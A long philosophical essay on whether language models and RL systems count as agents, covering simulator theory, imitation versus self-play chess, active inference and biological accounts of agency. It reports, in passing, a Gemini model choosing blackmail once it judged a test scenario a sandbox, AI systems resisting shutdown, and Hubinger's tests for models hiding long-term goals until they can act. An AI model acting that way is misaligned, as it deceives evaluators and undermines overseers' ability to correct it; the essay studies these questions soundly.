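The comparison with physics leaves room for simulacra to be agents. People are governed by physical laws that have no goals and don't favor one plan over another, yet we still consider them agents. So if a character in a model's output makes a plan, meets an obstacle and changes the plan, the fact that the underlying rule would just as readily have produced the opposite plan doesn't rule out the character being an agent.

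But the comparison fails in one respect, because a simulated character's choices don't control what happens to it in the way an agent's choices should. Whether a real burglar can open a lock depends on the lock, but when the base model in the first running case writes about a burglar, it writes both the attempt and the result, and the lock opens if that is how such stories tend to go. Janus notes that an ambitious villain's downfall is a predictable narrative pattern, so a simulacrum can fail however good its plan is.

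A scaffold removes this difficulty. When a frozen model continues the transcript of a careful programmer at work, the error messages come from a real computer, and whether the program runs depends on the code. The simulacrum's plan is now tested against something the model didn't write. This makes the programmer character a much better candidate for agency than the burglar, even if the weights are the same.

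Still, the candidate starts a conversation with skills and habits that it did not acquire through its own experience, and it may claim years of experience that it never had. The has-learned and can-learn readings therefore disagree about it as they do about Swampman, provided that what it picks up within the conversation counts as learning. It is less stable than Swampman, because a change of scene in the text can end it. A defender of simulacra could reply that an agent can be short-lived. It is harder to say what the agent is while many characters remain possible, because several candidates with different aims then fit everything the system has done.

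### Predicting people is harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so a system trained to predict text may need abilities the writers lacked. He thinks words like "imitator" obscure this by suggesting that a copy can be no better than the original. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the page could pick two primes and multiply them, which is easy, but a system predicting the page must factor each product, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, scientists writing a results section only had to run the experiment and record what happened, while a predictor has to foresee it.

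Yudkowsky also gives the example of human error. To predict which mistake someone will make, a mind would have to know that person very well, even though making the mistake takes no special skill. An actress with this knowledge could play the person and make the right mistakes on cue without being equally error-prone herself.

In a long reply under the post, a commenter accepts the conclusion that predicting text doesn't limit a system to human ability, but rejects much of the reasoning. The commenter points out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that perfectly predicting what reaches the retina would be about as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. No real system comes close to doing either. Brains and networks both have finite resources and use them where they reduce error most, so the difficulty of perfect prediction is little evidence of what a given network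 has learned. If a kind of mistake is predictable, the way to predict it with the fewest resources may be to reproduce the process that causes it, which is again imitation. Yudkowsky answered that he was only disputing the argument that a system trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. Both reject that argument, and they seem right to.

Another commenter used a similar example to separate prediction from simulation. A hash function turns a phrase into a string of characters, and it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a page gives the hash first and the phrase second. A simulator of the page's author would think of a phrase, compute its hash, write the hash and then write the phrase. Training on prediction instead teaches a model to give every hash character the same probability, unless it can guess the phrase in advance, and the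 model can't recover the phrase from the hash afterwards. Sampling from such a model produces a random string and then an unrelated phrase. The model treats its own random string as if someone who knew the phrase had written it, which is an error related to self-delusion.

These abilities don't make the predictor an agent, but they somewhat weaken Janus's picture. Yudkowsky's actress has her own knowledge and methods, so his comparison brings back a performer behind the mask, which Janus wanted to avoid. If prediction takes a lot of intelligent work that no character in the text is doing, then comparing the predictor to a blank physical law leaves out the most interesting part of the system.

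### Two chess networks

To an opponent, a chess network that copies expert moves and one trained by self-play, such as AlphaZero, both seem to be trying to win.

Take a position in which 70% of the recorded experts capture a pawn and 30% retreat a bishop, and suppose the capture loses to a reply that human opponents rarely find (the figures are invented). If the copying network gives the capture a probability p, its average penalty in this position is

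−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. If the copier cut the capture's probability to 0.1 because the capture loses, the penalty would rise to about 1.64, and training would push the probability back up. The self-play network will also capture the pawn at first, but once one side finds the refutation, the capture starts to lose games and its probability falls. Training therefore corrects the copier for departing from what people do and the self-play network for departing from what wins.

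The networks also differ in how they handle positions that the records don't cover. The copier will eventually play a move that no expert would have played, which leads to positions it has seen few or no examples of. Its next move is then likely to be worse, which takes the game further from the records, and it hasn't been trained to recover. The self-play network trained on the positions its own moves led to, including those that followed its blunders. But an opponent with a very different style might still steer the game into positions that self-play never reached.

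Janus asks whether a simulator trained only on the records of a reward-maximising agent would end up the same as the agent, and leaves the question open. In chess, the answer depends on which positions the records include. If the records came from the self-play network and included every position many times, a perfect copier would play the same moves with the same probabilities, and the two networks would differ only in how they were trained. Butlin would still call only the self-play network an agent. Any realistic set of records leaves out some positions, and in those the two networks would play differently because they were trained differently.

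### Copies that beat the originals

A copier like the one in the pawn example can play better than its teachers, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on games from the website Lichess between human players below a set rating. They gave the models the games as strings of characters, without boards, ratings or rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

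Their theory explains why this shouldn't work, and then why it can. Suppose k experts supply the data in equal shares and f₁, …, fₖ are their probabilities for each move in each position. A perfect predictor learns the average of the experts. If R measures how well a policy does on average, the predictor's result is

R(average) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k

and an average can't exceed its largest term. So a predictor that samples from exactly what it has learned never beats the best expert.

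A predictor can outplay the players it imitates if its sampling is changed. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely moves, and near zero the program almost always takes the likeliest one. Suppose the players find the best move 60% of the time and choose each of four bad moves 10% of the time. A predictor that samples normally is also right 60% of the time. At a temperature near zero it is almost always right, because the best move is the likeliest. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, which cancels mistakes that differ from player to player.

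The experiment supported this. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The gain came mostly from much better moves in a small share of positions, which fits how amateurs often play sensibly until one blunder decides the game. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the data. A vote also can't correct a mistake that most voters share. In the pawn example, a temperature near zero turns a 70% chance of the losing capture into near certainty.

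*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising (the vote just described), skill selection and skill generalization. The team used simulated experts with different areas of knowledge to generate training text from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. They found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass any single expert.

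Neither result required the model to try a move and learn from what followed, so whether a model outplays its teachers doesn't show whether it is an agent or an imitator. A sharper test would be whether it finds the right move in positions where its teachers all consistently play a wrong one. A self-play network can learn the right move by losing games with the wrong one, whereas an imitator would have to infer it from other positions, even though the game records show the wrong move.

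### How much of current ability is imitation?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, extends the argument from chess to language models in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He reasons that an AI that accomplishes something impressive must have some way of finding the right actions, since random ones would fail. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitative learning, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. He claims that language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitation during pretraining, and he cites several papers that play down what later RL adds.

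According to Byrnes, no human or animal learns by imitation in this strict sense. When someone predicts another person's next word, they predict a sound, but saying the word requires commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. A language model can directly output the token it predicts. This difference is perhaps the clearest mechanical reason to call language models imitators in a sense that doesn't apply to a child copying a parent.

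Byrnes asks what would happen if millions of language models spent the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world inside. People in a comparable position invented language, science and industry with no outside source of training data, but Byrnes believes that today's language models could not. He argues that errors would accumulate unless the models chose which new ideas to keep based on whether those ideas worked, which would reintroduce consequentialism.

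Commenters raised several objections, including that RL makes up a growing part of training, so papers written before that growth may no longer apply. In a related exchange, Byrnes said that what matters is whether RL has diluted the effects of pretraining until they are irrelevant, not how much computing RL uses. The distinction is fair, but his standard is very hard to meet. RL could supply a large enough share of a model's abilities to make "almost entirely" false long before pretraining stopped mattering.

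The same commenter made the more philosophical objection that people invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too. If the models in the box stagnate, the commenter argued, the fault lies in poor imitation rather than in imitation as such. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but can't imitate the change from one to the other in a way that carries over to a subject nobody has yet invented. This reply brings the dispute much closer to the interaction criterion, because Byrnes grants that the models have deep and wide knowledge but says they lack the ability to go on learning without limit.

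Another commenter doubted that there are only two routes, since people constantly revise their views after surprises, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes answered that surprises correct beliefs about how things are, while his two routes concern how a system chooses what to do. Good predictions alone don't determine which action to take in an unfamiliar situation. When asked directly why there is no third route, he mentioned conventional programming, which he doesn't expect to lead to superintelligence. He added that he would probably have heard of any other promising approach, which is a reasonable guess but not an argument that the list is complete.

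The models could still pursue goals even if Byrnes is right about where their abilities come from. The recorded text is full of people pursuing goals, and a system that has learned to continue that text has learned something about how to pursue them.

### Telling predictors from agents

If the distinction is real, it should show in behaviour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating language models as predictive models of the world and getting useful work from them by conditioning them carefully, which means giving them inputs whose likely continuation is the output one wants. Hubinger's follow-up, *Agents vs. Predictors*, suggests two markers that would show whether a model really is a predictive model.

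The first test is how sensitive a model is to information about the group being predicted. Suppose one model tries to be helpful and another predicts what a helpful AI would say. If both receive convincing evidence about what most helpful AIs do, the predictor should change its answers more, because the evidence is directly about what it is predicting. The agent may change its answers a little, since what other helpful systems do is some evidence of what is helpful. Hubinger therefore thinks the test can rank models but can't classify a single one, and it works only if the model believes the evidence.

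His second marker is aggregation. An agent is one individual, whereas a predictor gives weight to every individual who fits the context. Hubinger imagines AI systems that hide a long-term goal and behave well until they can act on it. If testers set a trap that 99% of such systems would see through, a real one would most likely reveal nothing, however often they repeated the trial. A model that merely predicts what such a system would do should reveal the goal in about 1% of its samples. In 200 samples, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that testers would have to sample at normal temperature, because a temperature near zero would suppress the 1% and make a predictor look like a single individual.

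Hubinger also describes a test that he credits to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez. The tester fills the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent should still behave well, since its past lapses don't change its aims, while a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad agent and continue the bad behavior. Similarly, a chess copier that takes the list of moves so far as input can predict another blunder after a string of them, because they suggest that the players are weak. A self-play network that takes only the position as input plays the move it rates highest, regardless of how the position arose.

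This test is less decisive for chatbots. A person shown a long record of their own poor work might conclude that poor work was wanted, and produce more of it to further a goal. Conversely, a predictor that further training has fixed firmly on one character, the reliable assistant, could still produce good work after seeing the bad examples, because they hardly alter its estimate of who is speaking. A model that resists the prompt has a stable character, which is part of what people expect from an agent, but that stability could come from either a goal or a very confident prediction.

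### Whether imitators are safer

The distinction also matters for risk. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, although they think some other kinds of AI might. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept its extinction. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's.

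Cohen and Hutter then answer several arguments to the contrary, one of which they trace to Yudkowsky. The argument is that good prediction requires choices about what to compute, so a strong predictor might contain a part that makes those choices to improve accuracy. That part might try to take control of the world's resources, since they would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this reasoning fits long-term goals best, and that an accurate next prediction is a very short-term one. They add that everything the part has ever done affected only the computation leading up to a prediction. The simplest explanation that fits its experience is that it can affect only that computation, and it has no reason to adopt a more complicated one in which it can also affect the outside world.

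Byrnes accepts that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not, but he denies that this offers much safety. He argues that language models will either keep getting their power from imitation or be made to get it from consequentialism. In the first case, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and developers will turn to some other method. In the second, they will stop being mere imitators. Either way, the most powerful systems will not be the safe kind. This objection challenges the relevance of Cohen and Hutter's claim about imitators, not its truth. It depends on Byrnes's unproved premise that there are only two routes, but a weaker version does not need that premise. Once developers train a model on whether its actions succeed, they are no longer training it to be indistinguishable from a person, so the argument from good imitation applies only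 to behaviour that the new training has not changed.

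## Is a closed loop with the world enough, or must an agent be alive?

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, treats agents as a kind of predictor, whereas the arguments so far have mostly treated "predictor" and "agent" as rival descriptions. It holds that an animal perceives, learns and acts to reduce the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it receives. A base model also reduces prediction error, so on this theory the question is what else it would need to be an agent.

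### Two ways to lower an error

A small calculation shows how one aim can produce both belief and action. Imagine a woman in a room at 17°C who has a settled expectation of being at 21°C. In a simplified form, the quantity she reduces is

F = ½(o − μ)² + ½w(μ − 21)²

where o is the temperature she senses, μ is her estimate of the temperature, and w is how firmly she holds the expectation. Let w be 1 and let her estimate start at 21, which gives F = 8. She can lower F by changing her estimate. At 19, halfway between what she senses and what she expects, F is 4, and no other estimate does better. To get below 4 she has to change the room. If she turns on a heater and the room warms to 21°C, F can fall to zero. But if she held the expectation loosely, with w at 0.01, she would simply conclude that the room is at about 17°C. F would drop to roughly 0.08, and she would have little reason to get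 up.

A firmly held expectation therefore works like a desire. But this isn't enough for agency, since a thermostat wired to a heater also brings its reading to a fixed value. Accounts of active inference usually add planning. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues in which the agent supposes that it has already reached its goal, then works out which actions would most probably have got it there.

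Active inference is also a recipe for building AI systems, and *The two conceptions of Active Inference* complains that writers rarely say whether they mean the recipe or the theory of agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use the recipe to make the theory precise. They propose that an AI system is an agent if its actions rest on its own beliefs and desires, if those actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and if an observer can trace them to those internal states. Their model agent has one set of probabilities for what it believes about the world and another for the observations it prefers, so it can believe that it is cold while preferring to be warm. It picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which in the standard form is

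G(plan) = −E[log p(observations | preferences)] − (expected information about hidden facts)

Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze that has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. A cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has the cheese. An agent that heads straight for an arm has an even chance of a shock. Checking the cue brings no cheese, but it resolves a fifty-fifty uncertainty, which is worth log 2, or about 0.69, in the information term, and it lets the agent choose the right arm afterwards. Wilson and colleagues then alter the agent's internal model and measure its empowerment, which is roughly how far its choice of action can determine what it will observe. They use this to distinguish systems with no agency, some agency and a lot of agency.

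This definition requires an agent to have separate beliefs and preferences, but not a body, a metabolism or a history of learning. A base model fits it badly because the model gives only a single probability for each outcome. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a storm sinking the ship in a story, nothing marks that number as either a belief or a preference.

### The missing half of the loop

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models are unusual active inference systems. They compare training to perception, and the model to someone who perceives the world only by overhearing human conversations, with the speakers and the year changing every few minutes. She often couldn't tell a news report from a fantasy tale. They think this explains some hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

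The usual objection is that a language model can't act. One reply is that its outputs are its actions, and that these affect the world when people post generated text on web pages, carry out plans that a chatbot suggested, feed model outputs into other software, or pick up ideas from what they read. Some of the resulting changes end up in public text, which developers collect to train later models. So a path already runs from the model's outputs through the world and back to its inputs.

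What language models lack, on this view, is speed. An animal sees the effect of a movement almost at once, whereas in 2023 a new generation of a model appeared about once a year, and little of what the previous one had done fed into its training. A frozen model that reads the results of its own web search has a closed loop of a kind, but Kulveit and colleagues call this a minimal version because what happens in use doesn't change the weights. They foresaw developers closing the gap in three ways:

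- Generated text gets into the training data of the next model.
- Developers fine-tune later versions on users' conversations with earlier ones.
- A model updates continuously from its own outputs and the responses to them.

The loop tightens from the first of these to the last, as the delay shrinks and successive models share more of their weights. The slower versions also need successive models to be similar enough for a later one to "self-identify" with an earlier one, because otherwise one system acts and another learns.

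Kulveit and colleagues predict that a tighter loop would make models better at recognising themselves. Similarly, someone trying to find herself on dozens of security camera feeds could look for her hair colour, but she would find herself fastest by waving and seeing which figure moves. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that models would learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if no developer tried to make them agents.

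That last prediction needs more than a closed loop. Suppose developers train a model on unfiltered samples of its own text. Writing ∇ for the direction in which training pushes the weights, the average push is

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = 0

where the sums run over every possible text x, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The model's outputs have come back to it, and on average it has learned nothing about which of them were worth producing. Training on the users' answers does teach it what tends to follow its outputs. But for the model to choose outputs that make the answers more predictable, something in training has to favour an output because of what it led to, which is Butlin's condition again.

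People do some of this favouring when they publish the outputs they like and delete the rest. A weaker effect needs no favouring. If a model wrongly describes a café as popular, readers may go there and write about the crowd, and the next model will be trained on text that supports the claim. If a prediction undermined itself, the new data would contradict it and retraining would change it. Repeated retraining can therefore preserve self-fulfilling predictions, and the world drifts towards what the models predict. This carries real risks, but it is hard to call it action when no part of the process selected the prediction for its result.

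### Believing an action into existence

A 2026 essay, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, written in a training programme for AI safety researchers, takes the opposite view from Wilson and colleagues on preferences. It argues that language models have no internal reward or utility function and only predict, but that they become something like agents because the world they have to predict contains them. A model trained to please users must anticipate what users expect of it, so an accurate model will come to include itself in what it predicts. Further training and system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) also narrow the range of scenarios it will readily continue, which gives it some of the stability that a mere source of simulacra lacks.

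The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" qualifies, because whenever the person believes she will grab the glass, she does. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" isn't, because the sun rises whatever she does. "I will freeze" isn't a goal either, because although it depends on her actions, she considers it unlikely. Formal theories of embedded agents, which have to predict their own actions as part of the world, face a related problem about what such predictions are evidence for.

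The definition of a goal is too broad, because it would make alerting the burglar a goal of the person who turns on the light, as long as she foresaw it. It is also too narrow, as the essay acknowledges, since a child who dreams of an Olympic medal doesn't think she will probably win one. The essay suggests that a long-term goal is a belief held so firmly that the predictor's other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, change to fit it. That is close to the firmly held expectation of 21°C in the cold room. If so, such a belief is in effect a preference, which the essay's account was meant to do without. The essay also acknowledges that it has no full mathematical model of any of this.

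The essay's main evidence is a finding by Google DeepMind researchers that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a test scenario as artificial and misbehaved anyway. When the model took the scenario for a puzzle or simulation, it might conclude that the unethical option was expected, but when it suspected a trap, it avoided the bait. In one run it reasoned that the scenario was "a clear AI safety sandbox" in which blackmail fitted the set-up. The essay argues that a system with real preferences would want the same outcome in any setting, while a predictor produces whatever makes the most coherent story.

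Gemini's behaviour fits the self-predictor account but doesn't establish it, because the behaviour equally fits a system that cares about consequences and believes the test has none. A person with stable preferences will rob a bank in a video game but not in her own town, because she thinks nobody gets hurt in the game. To distinguish the two explanations, testers would need a case where the model believes the stakes are real and the coherent continuation differs from the preferred outcome.

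### What a passive model lacks

*Predictive Minds*, by Kulveit and colleagues, replies to *Generating meaning*, a then-forthcoming article by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues. Pezzulo and colleagues agree that brains and generative AI both rely on models that predict their inputs, but they use active inference to distinguish the two. To stay alive, an organism needs a model that captures and controls how its own actions will affect its senses. Each action tests the model, and they regard this testing as essential to genuine understanding. They argue that generative AI learns passive models that aren't anchored to a body or a world in this way. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the distinction may mostly disappear once the AI's loop with the world is tighter.

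In a sequel by an overlapping team, *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, the dispute extends beyond speed to the order of training. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) define passive training as training on data that someone else selected and curated. They grant that robots built on language models may go through an interactive stage afterwards, though typically a much shorter one, but they object to this order. Suppose someone tells a robot to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. A human hearing this would connect the words to what they already know about reaching, gripping and breaking things. Developers of many current robots instead start with a language model and attach vision and movement to it.

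Their biological evidence supports the other side more than they seem to notice. They describe recordings from an immobilised roundworm, *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. Although the worm had no feedback from movement, its neural activity still passed through distinct states corresponding to crawling forward, reversing and turning. They interpret this as a largely preconfigured model of the movements the worm can make. Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their position, can also show organised activity before an animal has explored anything, and movement then aligns this activity with the surroundings. If action mostly calibrates an existing structure, that supports Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution. The starting structures still differ in content, because evolution shaped the worm's to move a particular body, while a language model's comes from text.

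*Generating meaning* is also about understanding, and it bears on agency only if acting requires that kind of understanding. A beginner can bake bread from a recipe without understanding why the dough must rest. Friston, the neuroscientist most closely associated with active inference, co-wrote both *Generating meaning* and the paper by Wilson and colleagues, whose definition of agency does not require a living body. The theory is evidently compatible with either view of whether an agent must be alive.

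Active inference also leaves open where a system's preferences should come from. An animal gets some of them from hunger and cold, while a program's designer specifies them. *The Problem of Meaning*, a 2022 paper, proposes that the drive to minimise expected free energy could itself serve as an artificial agent's own norm. It also reports the objection that such a program might only model an autonomous system, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that a real autonomous system may need a material body.

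### Three conditions and a bacterium

In *Transforming Agency*, the philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) develop that objection into a test. They accept that a language model does well on the view that thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations, for example from a forecast of rain to the advice to take an umbrella. They think that view is too generous, because it doesn't separate what a system does from what merely happens in it. They use three conditions from Barandiaran and others (2009), which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

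Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and thereby separate itself from its surroundings. Normativity requires that some outcomes be good or bad for the system because of what it needs to keep going. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to regulate its interactions with the environment according to those norms, so that it is the source of what it does. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its parts and the membrane around them, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it moves accordingly. When a nurse cares for a hospital patient, the care serves the patient's needs, but the last condition isn't met because the patient isn't the one acting.

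Language models fail on individuality, according to Barandiaran and Almendros, because people and machines outside the model keep it in existence. It is also unclear which thing would be the individual: the text being processed, the weights that process it, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever the program. Language models fail on normativity because they face no risk of breaking down if they act badly, and because the loss function that shaped them belongs to the developers. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model can often find the errors in its own answer when asked but doesn't notice them unprompted. This is now weak evidence, since they also say that developers build self-checking into reasoning models. More importantly, a model that catches its own mistakes might still have nothing at stake in them.

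Language models give a mixed result on interactional asymmetry. A prompt sets the model going, and it then proceeds passively to an answer. But its output becomes part of its input, and a good scaffold lets it change the conditions that shape its next steps. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains his lost agency through notes and photographs. The comparison almost undermines the case against the model's agency. If notes can restore his agency, then lack of memory isn't what disqualifies a frozen model with saved files. The difference must be that he has a life that gives the notes their point, and the model doesn't.

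Under such a test, learning by interaction is not sufficient for agency, and it doesn't seem necessary either. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games, but it doesn't sustain itself, and winning matters to it only in the sense that DeepMind set the reward. The bacterium's swimming counts as action even if the mechanism behind it is inherited. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil denied agency to single-celled organisms roughly because such mechanisms are inherited. The dung beetle, which was a problem for the interaction criterion, is not a problem for this test.

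Clémence Bergerot, who works on RL, gave a milder verdict at the May 2026 IVADO symposium. As Facal reports, she used nearly the same three criteria and found rudimentary forms of each in RL systems, which influence their environment and adjust to outcomes. But she said they fall short because their designers specify the goals, the architecture fixes the boundary between system and environment, and the designers' settings limit what the system can do. She concluded that agency comes in degrees. Barandiaran, who spoke at the same event, preferred to call current AI intelligence without agency, while Floridi has described it as agency without intelligence.

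### Systems that make themselves

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further than Barandiaran and Almendros and argues that no program running on an ordinary computer can be an agent, however large it is. He starts with how a living cell maintains itself. Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires controlled conditions inside the cell. Membranes and transport proteins, which are also products of metabolism, maintain those conditions by letting some substances in and others out. Each part limits and enables processes that produce the others, which Jaeger calls organisational closure. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up fuel, but it doesn't build the parts that channel its burning.

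For Jaeger, this organisation gives an organism its first goal, to go on existing, which nobody assigned to it. The organism must also act, for instance by swimming towards food, and evolved mechanisms can handle that without thought. A program has at best something like this ability to act. It may choose among tasks and model part of the world, but always on behalf of the people who supplied its instructions, data and objective.

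Jaeger argues that putting the program in a robot doesn't make it an agent. Engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that one machine can run any program. In a cell, the two produce each other. The genome codes for the enzymes that read it, as though a computer's tape contained instructions for building the head that reads it. A robot's control software doesn't build or repair the chips it runs on. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, but he says that no current AI system is organised that way and that a simulation would probably miss some of what organisms can do. He expects general intelligence, if it ever comes, to come from a biological laboratory.

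The separation between software and hardware counts less against agency than it seems to if the candidate for agency is the running machine rather than the abstract algorithm. Kulveit and colleagues, following the researcher Simon McGregor, distinguish having a tangible body from being physically situated, which means interacting physically with some part of the universe. A language model in use is situated even without a tangible body. Jaeger can correctly answer that this interaction doesn't maintain the machine, but then his case depends on self-maintenance, and the design of computers mainly explains why they lack it.

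His claim that a program's goals always come from outside is easier to dispute. Natural selection gave the bacterium the mechanisms that keep it alive, and the bacterium did not choose them, just as a network does not choose its reward. One possible objection is that a company has purposes to impose, while natural selection has none. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew this contrast at the symposium, using Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an inner source of purpose, and artefacts, which get their purpose from someone else. But people also take on many of their purposes from parents, teachers and employers, who do have aims, and they are still agents when they act on them. Jeff Sebo warned at the symposium against holding AI to a stricter standard than human beings, whom biology and upbringing shape. At most, a goal's outside origin counts against a system that can only carry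 the goal out.

### Life or agency?

A more basic reply is that all of this defines life, and being alive is different from being an agent. Suppose a man who depends on a ventilator and a feeding tube is dictating a novel. Other people and machines do much of the work of keeping him alive, yet he is certainly acting when he strikes out a chapter. His plan for the book and his judgement of the chapter seem to make this an action, while his metabolism seems to matter only because he would be dead without it. If a robot had such plans and judgements, it would seem arbitrary to say that it wasn't acting just because it couldn't grow its own parts.

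Jaeger could point out that the man's cells still make themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer. They think self-maintenance can take place in a network of habits as well as in metabolism. A person who writes every day becomes a writer. Her habit persists because she exercises it, and being a writer gives her standards by which a sloppy page is bad. Such a mental identity can give rise to norms that have little to do with survival. This view fits the novelist well. It also accounts for people who knowingly sacrifice their lives for a cause better than Jaeger's view does, since Jaeger treats them as exceptions explained by evolution or the peculiar condition of human beings.

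If habits can supply an agent's norms, those norms need not come from being alive, and the claim that machines can't be agents applies only to machines built so far. Learning also matters again, because habits form through a system's own past activity. An agent at this level must therefore have been shaped by what it has done, much as Räz required. A frozen model doesn't develop this way, and although an RL system does during training, its training program steers it with a reward that the system can't revise.

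Defenders of the biological view can still ask why a habit or a saved plan should matter to the thing that has it. When a thermostat sticks, the people in the room get cold, but the thermostat isn't harmed. Organisms are the clearest case of things for which failure is bad. That is a serious reason to look to biology, but not yet a reason to think that only an organism could have something at stake.

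A developer could give a language model a scaffold that lets it take paid work online, rent the servers it runs on, and save the routines that earned money. It would stop running if it earned too little. Unlike present systems, it would help to keep itself in existence, and some outcomes would threaten it. It would fail Jaeger's test because it rents its hardware rather than making it. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably ask whether its standards grew out of staying in business or came from a developer's instruction to do so. That seems the right question, and it doesn't depend on whether the system is alive. One could investigate it by withdrawing the instruction and checking whether the routines persisted.

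According to Facal, the symposium reached no consensus on embodiment, and there was a persistent tension in the discussions between those who define agency by what a system does and those who want a biological basis. When audience members asked about AI systems that seem to resist being shut down, some speakers thought that such behaviour might be an early form of agency, and others said that behaviour alone doesn't justify attributing desires. On Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions, a single act of resistance in a test is weak evidence of agency, since a model might have taken it from the stories about rebellious machines that Shanahan and colleagues mention. Resistance would be stronger evidence in a system that regularly did the work of keeping itself running, and whose other aims would fail if it stopped.

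## The case for judging by present behaviour and organisation

Some researchers are willing to call a program an agent, whatever its past, if it does what would achieve some goal and would do something else if that would achieve the goal instead. Unlike Räz and Butlin, they don't think it matters in itself how a system acquired its abilities. They also disagree with defenders of a biological test, because they don't think it matters in itself how a system keeps itself in existence. On this view, Swampman is an agent from the moment he appears.

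### The intentional stance

This approach owes most to Daniel Dennett, who described several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance uses what someone built it to do, so she can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing its circuits. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will take an undefended queen without seeing its code.

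Dennett holds that a system is an agent if the intentional stance is a good way to predict it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises his view as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. An observer can only say how well that description fits, which does not depend on the system's origins.

Judging by behaviour is difficult because a determined observer can find a goal in anything, even a falling stone, which might be said to want to reach the ground. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) answer in *Agents and Devices* that this goal doesn't explain the stone's curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program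 for the board game go, contains a network that plays well just by reacting to the position. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot.

### Comparing two kinds of description

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two sets of hypotheses. A "device" hypothesis states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An "agent" hypothesis names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, with some rate of error. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the actions the system actually took. Let D be the weighted average of these probabilities over the device hypotheses, and A the weighted average over the agent hypotheses. If the observer starts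 with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

Because A and D are averages, a set of hypotheses that could have fitted almost any behaviour gets little credit for fitting this one.

They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the previous move and on what was in the square ahead. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. The method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it ran in circles or simply turned at each wall, the method classified it as a device.

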